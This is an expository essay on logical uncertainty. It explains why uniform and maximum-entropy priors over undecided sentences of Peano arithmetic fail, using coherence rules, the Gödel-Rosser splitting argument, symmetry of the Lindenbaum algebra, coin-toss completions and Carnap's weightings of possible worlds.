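# Why uniform and maximum entropy priors over undecided mathematical sentences break down

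## What it means to give an undecided sentence a probability

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that a reasoner could settle by thought alone, given enough time. The usual example is the 10^100th digit of pi, which has a fixed value that a known procedure would produce, though nobody has the computing power to run the procedure that far. Since about 1950, statisticians, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have looked for a sensible way to give such claims probabilities. Many of their proposals are based on either a uniform prior or a maximum entropy prior. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts from, before updating on proofs or other evidence. A uniform prior treats all the open possibilities alike, and a maximum entropy prior spreads probability as evenly as the reasoner's information allows. Both work well for dice but break down for mathematical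 sentences, in ways that differ from one version to the next, and the repairs have problems of their own.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks readers about the 10^100th digit of pi and expects them to give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though nothing about the digit is random. When Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that pi is normal in base 10, which would imply that each digit appears equally often in the long run. Computers won't reach the 10^100th digit soon either. The record computation described in Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) took nearly 110 days on a single server and reached 314 trillion digits, and the 10^100th digit is about 3 × 10^85 times further out.

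Uncertainty about an undecided sentence differs from uncertainty about a coin toss. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a program that an observer knows. She might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin she did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even and she has not worked it out. She has to look at the coin to resolve the first uncertainty, but she can resolve the second by thinking, so her probabilities should change as she thinks.

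### Sentences, proofs and completions

In logic, a sentence is a statement in a formal language that is either true or false once one has fixed what its symbols refer to. The languages here are first-order, which means they have symbols for objects, functions and relations, along with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Axioms are sentences taken as starting points, and a program must be able to recognise them. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. A sentence is a theorem if it has a proof and refutable if its negation has one. A theory is a set of sentences, typically some axioms and everything that follows from them.

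The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. A few axioms fix how these behave, and the rest are instances of induction: if zero has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each property the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine. Because the digit of pi can be calculated in finitely many steps, PA proves the correct value and refutes the other nine, though writing out the proofs would take longer than anyone has.

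Other sentences are independent of the axioms, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor refute them. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms that a program can recognise, and that supports a modest amount of arithmetic, has an independent sentence in its own language. By the second, no such system can prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

A completion of PA is a consistent set of sentences that contains the axioms and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. The set of all true sentences about the natural numbers is one completion. There are many others, since for any independent sentence some completions contain it and some contain its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list the members of any completion.

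An undecided sentence is one that the reasoner has so far neither proved nor refuted, like the one about the digit of pi. "Not yet proved" also describes a reasoner at a certain date, whereas "unprovable in PA" depends only on the axioms. The sentences unprovable in PA are the independent ones and the refutable ones, such as 0 = 1. Some "unprovable" sentences are true, including Goodstein's theorem, which says that every number sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 using methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. The theorem is therefore independent of PA, but mathematicians are still sure it is true.

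The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes the idea that Gödel found truths nobody can prove as a common misunderstanding. Provability is always relative to a system, and any sentence has a trivial proof in a system that includes it as an axiom. Independence also does not determine whether a sentence is true. The continuum hypothesis, that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, is independent of the usual axioms of set theory, and according to the encyclopedia there is no indication whether it should count as true, false or neither. A reasoner facing an undecided sentence usually does not know whether it is provable, refutable or independent.

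### The rules of coherence

Suppose that P gives every sentence a number. What must P satisfy to count as a probability? Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, uses four rules, with "provable", "refutable" and "implies" all relative to the chosen axioms:

- If A is refutable, P(A) = 0.
- If A is provable, P(A) = 1.
- If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

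Probabilities that obey all four rules are coherent, and the familiar laws follow from these rules. When B is "not A", the last rule gives P(A) + P(not A) = 1 + 0, because "A or not A" is provable and "A and not A" is refutable. So P(not A) = 1 − P(A). Since "A and B" implies A, the third rule gives P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Equivalent sentences imply each other, so they must have equal probability. If A and B are incompatible, P(A and B) is zero, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

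Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that an assignment giving the axioms probability 1 is coherent exactly when it comes from a probability distribution over models, meaning structures in which all the axioms hold. P(A) is then the chance that A holds in a model drawn at random. Every model makes each sentence true or false and so determines a completion, which means a coherent prior amounts to a probability distribution over completions.

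The traditional defence of coherence is about betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone gives A a probability of 0.75 and "not A" a probability of 0.30. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and gets back $100, because exactly one ticket pays. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

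### The problem of logical omniscience

The second rule is demanding because it gives every theorem probability 1, however long its shortest proof. If the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7, then "the digit is 7" is a theorem and has probability 1, the claims for the other nine values have probability 0, and anyone who gives each value 1/10 is incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point with the third rule. If a claim about a digit is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

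This is the problem of logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues say it was recognized at least as early as 1950, by the statistician I. J. Good. They list the philosopher Ian Hacking (1967) among those who would require the inequality between A and B only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. They point out that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

Real mathematicians often fail the standard. Demski repeats Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, who wrongly believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication and primes, this belief implies that 0 = 1. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, is more careful about what such cases establish, because "credence", the philosopher's word for degree of belief, is a theoretical term. We observe only behaviour, such as a person saying that she does not know the 12th digit of pi, or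 miscounting her change and accusing the cashier of getting it wrong. A theory of belief has to account for that behaviour, and giving up credence 1 in all necessary truths is the most obvious way to do it, but not the only one.

The betting argument also loses much of its force here. Suppose again that the digit is a 7, and that a reasoner who gives each value 1/10 sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is a 7. She is certain to lose 90 cents. But only a bookmaker who could compute the digit would know which ticket to buy, and no such bookmaker exists. (Logical induction, the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, builds on this by guarding only against betting strategies that a program can work out efficiently.)

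A coherent reasoner also cannot learn anything from a proof. The usual way to update on new information T is to replace P(X) with P(X and T)/P(T). If T is a theorem, P(T) is already 1 and P(X and T) equals P(X), so the update leaves P(X) unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from physics. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and he rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had learned only a logical fact and made no new observation.

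Coherence suits independent sentences far better than undecided sentences that are theorems. A probability distribution over completions of PA can give "PA is consistent" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and a reasoner who comes to accept that sentence can discard the completions that contain its negation and rescale the rest. But the four rules also allow completions that contain "some number has property F" along with "0 does not have F", "1 does not have F" and so on for ever. A further rule, the Gaifman condition, is meant to prevent this. If an undecided sentence is a theorem, coherence requires a probability of 1, so the reasoner cannot express any doubt about it.

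### Indifference and entropy

Where coherence allows more than one prior, choosing one requires a further principle. Under the principle of indifference, a person should give two claims equal probability if her evidence supports neither more than the other. If she knows only that a six-sided die is symmetrical, she should give each face a probability of 1/6.

The difficulty is deciding which possibilities to treat as equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres. If equal ranges of length are equally likely, the probability that the side is under 2 centimetres is 1/3. But a side under 2 centimetres means an area under 4 square centimetres, and the area lies between 1 and 16, so if equal ranges of area are equally likely, the probability is 3/15, or 1/5. Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes looked for an answer that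 does not change with the unit of measurement. Their approach gives equal probability to equal ratios, so the ranges from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4, each a doubling, get probability 1/2. The philosopher Roger White defends the principle of indifference by replying that the judgements of symmetry behind the first two answers contradict each other, so at least one of them is mistaken. That may be right, but it does not identify which one. A similar problem arises for sentences, because the same possibilities can be divided up differently depending on the vocabulary and grammar used to describe them.

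Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy extends indifference to cases where the reasoner knows something relevant. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over possibilities of which exactly one is true. For probabilities p₁, …, pₙ it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where a possibility of probability zero contributes nothing. The principle is to choose, among all the distributions that fit what one knows, the one with the highest H.

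Take two sentences A and B. There are four outcomes: both true, only A true, only B true, neither true. With logarithms to base 2, the even distribution (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) has entropy 2. The lopsided (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8) has 1.75, and certainty about one outcome has 0. To see that nothing beats the even distribution, switch to natural logarithms and use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the outcomes with positive probability,

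H − ln 4 = Σ pᵢ ln(1/(4pᵢ)) ≤ Σ pᵢ(1/(4pᵢ) − 1) = Σ (1/4 − pᵢ) ≤ 0.

So H is at most ln 4, and it equals ln 4 only if every pᵢ is 1/4. With no constraints, maximising entropy gives the uniform distribution.

If the reasoner has grounds for the constraint P(A) = 0.8, maximizing entropy gives 0.4 to each of the two outcomes where A is true and 0.1 to each of the other two. If instead her only constraint is a proof that A implies B, she rules out the outcome where only A is true and gives the other three 1/3 each, so P(A) falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and P(B) rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The prior therefore depends on which combinations of truth values she knows to be impossible, and for arithmetic no program can identify them all.

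### What a program can compute

How serious that is depends on what the program must do. A probability is computable if a program can take any requested accuracy, output an approximation guaranteed to be that accurate, and then stop. For example, the chance that a random point in a square falls inside the largest circle that fits in the square is π/4, which is computable because a program can produce as many of its decimals as requested.

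A set is enumerable if a program can list its members, in any order, even if it cannot identify the things that are not members. The theorems of PA are enumerable because a program can go through all finite lists of formulas, check which ones are proofs, and print the last line of each proof. The program eventually prints every theorem. If it has not yet printed a sentence, the sentence may have a long proof or no proof, and no general procedure can determine which.

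A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that settle on it, even if there is no way to compute how close the current guess is. Consider the function that gives 1 to each theorem of PA and 0 to every other sentence. A program can start with the guess 0, search for a proof, and switch to 1 if it finds one. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but a 0 might still change however long the program has run. (This function is not a coherent prior, since an independent sentence and its negation would both get 0.) Demski constructs a coherent prior that is limit computable. Its approximations are in one respect more realistic than the prior itself, because they treat a theorem whose proof is too long to find in the time available like a sentence that has no proof.

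### Four tests for a prior

The first test is coherence, though few people now require a reasoner with limited time to be fully coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues ask for full coherence in the limit of unlimited thinking, and approximate coherence before then. If a reasoner sees that a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input, her probabilities for the two outputs should sum to no more than 1, even if she has not run the program.

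The second is independence from language, meaning that restating a claim in a different vocabulary or grammar should not change its probability. The square example shows how easily it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports dependence on language as the most common worry about the version of indifference that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap built on the symmetries of a language.

A good reasoner should also be able to learn. She should update her probabilities for undecided sentences as she finds proofs and notices patterns. For example, if late digits of pi are hard to predict, she should end up giving each possible value a probability near 1/10. She should not start at 0 or 1 on a sentence without a proof or refutation, because ordinary updating can never move a probability from either extreme.

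The last requirement is that the probabilities be computable, at least in the limit. Good asked for a computable method as early as 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this requirement rules out a 2013 proposal by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, which has no computable approximation.

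## Why undecided sentences cannot all have the same probability

The simplest way to apply the principle of indifference to mathematics is to give every undecided sentence the same probability. A reasoner who has neither proved nor refuted a sentence seems to have no more reason to favour it than to favour its negation, so both should get 1/2. The problems with this kind of reasoning were known long before anyone applied it to mathematical sentences. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), replacing the clumsier "Principle of Non-Sufficient Reason", and argued in the same chapter that it leads to contradictions.

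Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a book. We have no reason to prefer "this book is red" to its negation, so the principle of indifference gives it a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to "this book is black" and to "this book is blue", though at most one of the three can be true. Keynes argued that we cannot fix this by first counting the incompatible alternatives, because every proposition has infinitely many. Whatever b is, "b and not a" is incompatible with a. He also gave an example with compatible claims. If "this is red" and "this is a red book" both have probability 1/2, then the object is certain to be a book if it is red.

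In another of Keynes's examples, someone who knows nothing about the sizes of countries considers where a man lives. She has no reason to prefer Great Britain to France, Ireland to France, or the British Isles to France. If she treats each of the first two pairs as equally likely, the man is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France, which contradicts treating the third pair as equally likely. Keynes did not think that knowing the names of two parts of the British Isles was evidence about how many people live there.

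The economist W. S. Jevons assigned probability 1/2 to "a Platythliptic Coefficient is positive", arguing that no other probability would be reasonable. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also assign 1/2 to the coefficient being a perfect cube. George Boole had preferred to represent complete ignorance by the indefinite expression 0/0, and Keynes also held that some probabilities have no numerical value.

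The digits of pi cause the same difficulty. "The 10^100th digit of pi is 0" is undecided, and so are the corresponding sentences for 1 to 9. If each gets probability 1/2, the total is 5, but only one of the ten sentences can be true, so the total should be at most 1. Giving each sentence 1/10 avoids this, but then "the digit is even" gets 1/2, so undecided sentences no longer all have the same probability.

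### The one-half rule

One might hope to save the rule by applying it only to independent sentences, which no amount of searching will settle. BenjaminFox, a member of the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed this in a 2014 post called *An Attempt at Logical Uncertainty*. The post was mainly about theorems that nobody has proved yet. It gives a theorem A whose shortest proof has length L the probability

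P(A) = 1/2 + 2^(−L).

An axiom has a proof of length 1 and gets probability 1, while a theorem whose shortest proof has length 10 gets about 0.501. A refutable sentence gets 1 minus the probability of its negation. A sentence with neither a proof nor a refutation gets exactly 1/2, because either it or its negation is true, and by symmetry the two should be equally probable.

Other members of the forum pointed out that this breaks the rules of coherence. If the axioms prove that no two of three independent sentences are true together, and each sentence gets 1/2, then the claim that one of the three is true should get 3/2. Another contradiction, as in Keynes's red book example, can arise when A, B and "A and B" are all independent. If all three get 1/2, then "A and not B" gets 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and so does "B and not A". The reasoner is then certain that A and B are equivalent, even when the axioms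 do not prove this.

The formula for theorems has a similar fault. If the shortest proof of A has length 3, A gets probability 0.625. The obvious way to prove "A or B" is to prove A and add one step. If there is no shorter way, "A or B" gets probability 0.5625, which is less than A's probability even though A implies "A or B". One member also objected that the reasoner has to find the shortest proof to calculate the probability, and by then she may as well give the theorem probability 1.

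BenjaminFox conceded the point about the 3/2, calling the proposal more of a "probability assignment" than a probability measure. The post's method of updating also differs from ordinary conditioning. When the reasoner proves something, she adds it to her axioms and recalculates all the probabilities. If she accepts A as a new axiom and B is still independent, B stays at 1/2, whereas conditioning on A would raise it to P(A and B)/P(A) = 1.

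### Every independent sentence splits in two

No single probability, whether 1/2 or another number, works for every undecided sentence. Let A be "the 10^100th digit of pi is even" and let B be "the next digit is even". A, "A and B" and "A and not B" are all undecided. Without computing either digit, a reasoner can see that "A and B" and "A and not B" are incompatible, and that A is true exactly when one of them is. If the reasoner gives every undecided sentence the same probability p, and adds correctly in a case this easy, then the probability of A is the sum of the other two, so p = 2p and p must be 0. But "not A" is also undecided, and either A or "not A" is true, so 2p = 1, which contradicts p = 0.

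This example doesn't apply to a fully coherent reasoner, because she already assigns probability 0 or 1 to each claim about the digits. For her, the argument has to use independent sentences, and every independent sentence must split into two others. The Gödel-Rosser theorem, the form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that assumes only that the axioms are consistent, guarantees this. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives a version, verified by the proof checker Lean, for theories that include a certain fragment of PA.

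Let A be any sentence independent of PA, and add it to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory, PA + A, is consistent because PA does not refute A, and a program can still recognise its axioms. By the theorem, PA + A neither proves nor refutes some sentence B. Consider "A and B" and "A and not B".

- PA cannot refute "A and B", since PA + A would then prove "not B".
- PA cannot refute "A and not B", since PA + A would then prove B.
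- PA cannot prove either of them, since each implies A, and PA does not prove A.

Both are therefore independent of PA. They are incompatible, and A is equivalent to "one or the other is true", so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

No coherent prior gives all independent sentences the same probability. Suppose every sentence independent of Peano arithmetic has probability p, and let A be one of them. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some sentence B is still undecided when A is added as an axiom. Then "A and B" and "A and not B" are both independent of Peano arithmetic. They are mutually exclusive and their disjunction is equivalent to A, so p = 2p and p must be 0. But "not A" is also independent, and the probabilities of A and "not A" must sum to 1, so p must be 1/2, which is a contradiction.

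Rosser's improvement matters here because A may be false. The older form of the theorem, which Saitou and Noguchi also checked, assumes that the theory proves no false sentence of a certain simple kind. For example, "PA is inconsistent" is independent of PA, and adding it as an axiom gives a consistent theory that proves a false sentence of this kind.

This splitting can be repeated indefinitely. After n rounds, A has been split into 2^n mutually incompatible independent sentences, at least one of which has probability no greater than P(A)/2^n. Every coherent prior therefore gives some independent sentences probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, and their negations probabilities arbitrarily close to 1.

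It is also not clear that anyone should want undecided sentences to have equal probabilities. Let A be "PA is consistent" and let B be "PA + A is consistent". PA + A neither proves B (by Gödel's second theorem) nor refutes it, so A splits into two undecided cases, "A and B" and "A and not B". Someone who trusts PA enough to accept A will usually trust PA + A too, and will think "A and B" far more probable than "A and not B". Keynes allowed for this kind of judgement. He held that merely understanding a proposition can give us evidence about it, which we must consider before applying the principle of indifference.

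### Indivisible alternatives and symmetry

Keynes's own repair was to restrict the principle to indivisible alternatives. It does not apply if we know that one of the alternatives divides into two possible, incompatible alternatives of the same form. "The die shows a 4" does not divide into further claims of the form "the die shows n", so dice are safe, whereas "he lives in the British Isles" divides into "he lives in Great Britain" and "he lives in Ireland". He noticed that the condition can never hold when the alternatives have nothing in common except being propositions, because any a divides into "a and b" and "a and not b". The Gödel-Rosser theorem makes this exact for PA by supplying a b for which both parts are possible. (Reasoners who consider only a finite pool of sentences do have indivisible alternatives, namely the possible combinations of truth values.)

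Logicians express the point with the Lindenbaum algebra of PA, whose members are classes of sentences. Two sentences belong to the same class if PA proves them equivalent, in which case any coherent prior must give them the same probability. "And", "or" and "not" work on the classes as they do on sentences. The theorems form one class, the refutable sentences form another, and the remaining classes contain the independent sentences. An atom is a class, other than the refutable one, that does not split into two smaller ones. The splitting argument shows that PA's algebra has no atoms. The algebra is also countable, meaning that one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, because one can number the sentences.

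These two facts determine the algebra's whole structure, because any two countable algebras of this kind without atoms are isomorphic, as *An alternative to back-and-forth* (2020) proves. This means that their members can be matched one to one in a way that preserves "and", "or" and "not". Saitou and Noguchi conclude that PA shares its algebra with much weaker theories of arithmetic and, if standard set theory is consistent, with set theory too.

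An algebra this uniform has many symmetries, which give a more general argument against equal treatment. A symmetry rearranges the classes while preserving "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a reasoner knows only which sentences imply which. If a symmetry takes A to B, she knows the same things about B in relation to the rearranged sentences as she knows about A in relation to the originals, so indifference would require P(A) = P(B).

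For any two independent sentences A and B, some symmetry takes A to B. The sentences that imply A and the sentences that imply B each form a countable algebra without atoms, so one can match the two algebras. One can likewise match the sentences that imply "not A" with those that imply "not B". Every sentence is equivalent to "C or D", where C implies A and D implies "not A", so the two matchings together determine a symmetry of the whole algebra. A prior that respects every symmetry must therefore give all independent sentences the same probability, which the splitting argument has already ruled out.

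The argument can be stated geometrically using the Cantor set, the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Its points correspond to the completions of PA, and each sentence corresponds to the region containing the completions in which it is true. According to *Countable products and countable sums of compact metrizable spaces* (2021), the symmetries of the Cantor set are the same as those of the countable algebra without atoms. Long (2025), in *Non-amenability of mapping class groups of infinite-type surfaces and graphs*, gives a short proof that no probability on the Cantor set is preserved by all of these symmetries. Take a region A that is not the whole set. One symmetry moves A onto a part of itself, and another moves A onto a second part of itself that does not overlap the first. If both symmetries preserve the probability m, then m(A) ≥ 2m(A), so m(A) = 0. By the same argument,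 the rest of the set also has probability 0, so the total is 0 instead of 1.

A reasoner who disregards the symmetries that no program can calculate, which are most of them, is still left with one that takes A to B. Pour-El and Kripke showed in *Deduction-preserving "recursive isomorphisms" between theories* (1967) that a program can match the algebras of two such theories. Applying their result to PA + A and PA + B, and again to PA + "not A" and PA + "not B", gives this symmetry.

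A better reply is that sentences differ in ways the algebra leaves out. Saitou and Noguchi note that the algebras of PA and set theory are no longer isomorphic if one adds an operation that takes each sentence to the claim that it is provable. Sentences also differ in length, in the symbols they contain and in what they are about. A prior can use any of these differences to give sentences different probabilities, but someone has to decide which differences count. The symmetry argument shows only that implication alone cannot determine which sentences should get different probabilities.

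Some coherent priors keep a good deal of symmetry. *There are no minimal essentially undecidable Theories* (2022) points out that PA's algebra is isomorphic to that of propositional logic, whose formulas are built from letters p, q, r, ... using "and", "or" and "not". So there is an infinite list of sentences that behave like the letters, in that every assignment of truth values to them is consistent with PA and every other sentence is equivalent in PA to some combination of them. Tossing a fair coin for each sentence on the list gives a coherent prior. But there are many such lists, and the symmetries take one to another, so any independent sentence appears on some list and gets probability 1/2 there. Also, no program can produce a complete list. If one could, a program could test whether a sentence is a theorem of PA by searching for a proof that it is equivalent to a combination of the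 listed sentences and then checking a truth table, but no program can decide which sentences are theorems.

Requiring as much symmetry as possible does not pick out a single prior. Niemiec (2025), in *Automorphism groups of measures on the Cantor space. Part II*, found uncountably many highly symmetrical probability distributions on the Cantor set that give every region a positive probability. They are highly symmetrical in that whenever two ways of cutting the set into finitely many regions have the same probabilities, piece for piece, some symmetry of the distribution takes one to the other.

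### A coin for every sentence

Another idea is to keep the value 1/2 and deal with the contradictions afterwards. Tossing a separate fair coin for each sentence, and calling the sentence true if the coin lands heads, gives a uniform prior over all the ways of labelling sentences true or false. Most of these labellings are contradictory, since they can make both A and "not A" true. The natural remedy is to discard every labelling that is not a completion of PA and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

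The remedy fails because the completions have a total probability of 0, so rescaling would mean dividing 0 by 0. Choose n independent sentences and pair each with its double negation, so that no sentence appears in two pairs. A completion has to give both members of a pair the same label. Two fair coins agree with probability 1/2, so all n pairs agree with probability 2^−n, which is less than one in a million for 20 pairs. Every completion meets this condition for every n, so the total probability of the completions is at most 2^−n for every n and must be 0.

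A program cannot avoid this problem by using the coin tosses more cleverly. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) cites a theorem by Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare that the completions of PA are "negligible". This means that a program that labels the sentences one after another, using coin tosses in any way, has probability 0 of producing a completion. Any random procedure with a positive probability of producing one must therefore include a step that no program can carry out.

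### Coins only where there is a choice

Checking for consistency is such a step. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) describes the Lindenbaum construction, a standard way of building a completion. The construction goes through a list of all sentences in order. It accepts each sentence unless PA, together with the sentences already accepted, refutes it, in which case it accepts the negation. A program can only approach the resulting completion in the limit.

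A prior based on a single completion of PA gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, so updating can never change anything. Mercier and colleagues avoid this by mixing several completions with different weights. Another way is to build a completion with fair coins. The reasoner goes through a list of all sentences. If PA and the sentences accepted so far prove or refute the next one, she accepts it or its negation accordingly. Otherwise, she tosses a coin to choose between them. The result is always a completion, so giving each sentence the probability that it ends up in the completion yields a coherent prior. If a sentence is independent of PA and kth on the list, she has tossed the coin at most k times when she settles it, and some sequence of results leads to each outcome. Its probability therefore lies between 2^−k and 1 − 2^−k, so it is never 0 or 1.

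However, the prior depends on the order of the list. Let A and B be sentences for which PA allows all four combinations of truth values. If A and B come first, the reasoner tosses a coin for each, and "A and B" gets probability 1/4. Now suppose the list starts with "A and B", followed by A and then B. The reasoner accepts "A and B" with probability 1/2, in which case both sentences are true. Otherwise she tosses for A. If she accepts A, which has overall probability 1/4, B has to be false. If she rejects A, she tosses for B, and the two remaining outcomes get 1/8 each. So P(A) = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and P(B) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. If the list starts with "A or B" instead, both probabilities fall below 1/2.

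| Start of the list | P(A and B) | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "A and B", A, B | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| "A or B", A, B | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

Every toss is fair in all three cases, but only the order A, B gives the four outcomes equal probability and therefore the highest entropy.

Changing the order of the list can bring the probability of A as close to 0 or 1 as one likes. By the splitting argument, A has any number of incompatible independent parts. If n of them come first on the list, with at least one part left out, and A comes next, the reasoner rejects A only if she rejects all n parts and then A itself, so P(A) = 1 − 2^−(n+1). With nine parts ahead of it, A has a probability of 1023/1024. Putting nine parts of "not A" first instead lowers the probability of A to 1/1024. The reasoner has the same axioms and has proved the same things in both cases. The number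 of parts of A that happen to come early on a list is no more evidence for A than, in Keynes's example, the number of names for parts of the British Isles is evidence about where a man lives.

Listing the sentences from shortest to longest would remove the freedom to choose an order case by case, but length depends on the language. If someone introduces a single symbol that means "A and B", the conjunction moves up the list, perhaps ahead of A and B themselves, and the probabilities of all three can change even though nobody has learned anything about arithmetic. Demski's prior draws sentences at random instead of following a fixed list, so it doesn't require choosing an order, but it still needs a rule for how often to draw each sentence.

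## Equal weights on possible worlds, 1950 to 1964

Giving sentences equal probability leads to contradictions because sentences, unlike possible worlds, overlap and divide into one another. In a possible world, every sentence of a language is either true or false, and exactly one world is actual. A reasoner can give the worlds weights that sum to 1 and define a sentence's probability as the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. These probabilities are coherent, as any distribution over models is, provided that "provable" means provable by logic alone.

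Carnap outlined a theory of this kind in *On Inductive Logic* (1945) and presented it in full in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He began with a universe of finitely many named individuals. For every atomic sentence, such as "a has property F" or "a stands in relation R to b", a state description contains either the sentence or its negation, so it describes one possible world completely. Carnap pointed out that the usual laws of probability hold for any positive weights assigned to the state descriptions that sum to 1, so the laws alone determine hardly any probabilities. He thought the principle of indifference contradictory in its general form, but he wanted a reasoner to treat all individuals "on a par".

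### Two ways to weight eight worlds

Suppose there are three individuals, a, b and c, and one property, F. Each individual either has F or lacks it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. The simplest choice is to give each world a weight of 1/8, and Carnap thought that Ludwig Wittgenstein had this weighting in mind in the *Tractatus*. "a is F" is true in four worlds, so it gets 1/2. Likewise, "a and b are F" gets 1/4, "everything is F" gets 1/8, and "something is F" gets 7/8. These numbers are consistent because only the worlds, not the sentences, are assigned equal probability.

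However, a reasoner with these weights cannot learn from experience. If she observes that a and b are both F, two equally weighted worlds remain, one in which c is F and one in which it is not, so the probability that c is F is still 1/2. The same happens with more individuals. Equal weights make each individual like a separate toss of a fair coin, and a thousand heads in a row are no evidence about the next toss. Carnap rejected the weighting for this reason.

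He preferred to divide the probability equally among the possible numbers of Fs, and then divide each share equally among the worlds with that number. With three individuals, there can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 Fs, so each number gets 1/4.

| Number of Fs | Number of worlds | Weight of each world if worlds are equal | Weight of each world if numbers of Fs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
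| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The probability that a and b are both F is now 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and the probability that all three are F is 1/4. After observing that a and b are F, the reasoner gives "c is F" a probability of (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4. In general, the reasoner follows Laplace's rule of succession, so if s of the first n individuals are F, the next one is F with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2).

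She can learn because her weights are uneven. The two worlds in which all the individuals are alike have half of the total probability, and the six mixed worlds share the other half. The entropy of her weights is about 2.79 bits, compared with 3 bits for equal weights on worlds. Maximising entropy without constraints would therefore bring back equal weights, which rule out learning.

Carnap's weighting also depends on the language. Suppose someone adds a second property, G, to it. There are now four kinds of individual (F and G, F only, G only, neither), and 20 ways to say how many of the three individuals are of each kind. Carnap's method gives each of these distributions a probability of 1/20. In four of them all three individuals are F, so "all three are F" gets 1/5. Six have exactly two Fs, and by symmetry the individual that is not F is c in a third of those cases, which adds 1/10 to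 the probability that a and b are both F. That probability is therefore 3/10. After observing that a and b are F, the reasoner gives "c is F" a probability of (1/5)/(3/10) = 2/3 instead of 3/4, even though she has learned nothing about which individuals are G.

### General laws with probability zero

Neither weighting gives general laws much chance in a large universe. With n individuals and equal weights on worlds, "everything is F" has probability 2^−n, which is below one in a million for 20 individuals. If each possible number of Fs has equal weight instead, the probability is 1/(n + 1), because "everything is F" corresponds to one of n + 1 possible numbers. Fagin (1976) gives the same figure in *Probabilities on Finite Models* and points out how slowly it shrinks. Both probabilities tend to 0 as n grows, and Carnap defined probabilities for an infinite universe as the limits of those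 for finite ones, so "everything is F" has probability 0 in an infinite universe under both weightings.

Under the weighting that Carnap preferred, a reasoner who has seen s individuals, all of them F, gives "all n individuals are F" a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 1). After a thousand Fs in a universe of a million, this is about 0.1%. In an infinite universe it stays at 0 however many Fs she sees, so she is certain that some individual is not F, even though after a thousand Fs she gives the next individual a probability of 1001/1002 of being F.

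*Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) describes giving probability 0 to a consistent sentence as a kind of dogmatism. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) lists the ability to confirm universal claims among its requirements for a prior.

Carnap replied that people do not need laws to make predictions. An engineer who uses a law of physics to build a bridge needs to know that it will hold for this bridge, not that it holds everywhere in the universe for all time. Carnap proposed measuring the support for a law by the probability that its next instance will conform to it. This is reasonable for engineering but doesn't work well for mathematics, because someone who asks whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes wants to know about all of them, not just the next one.

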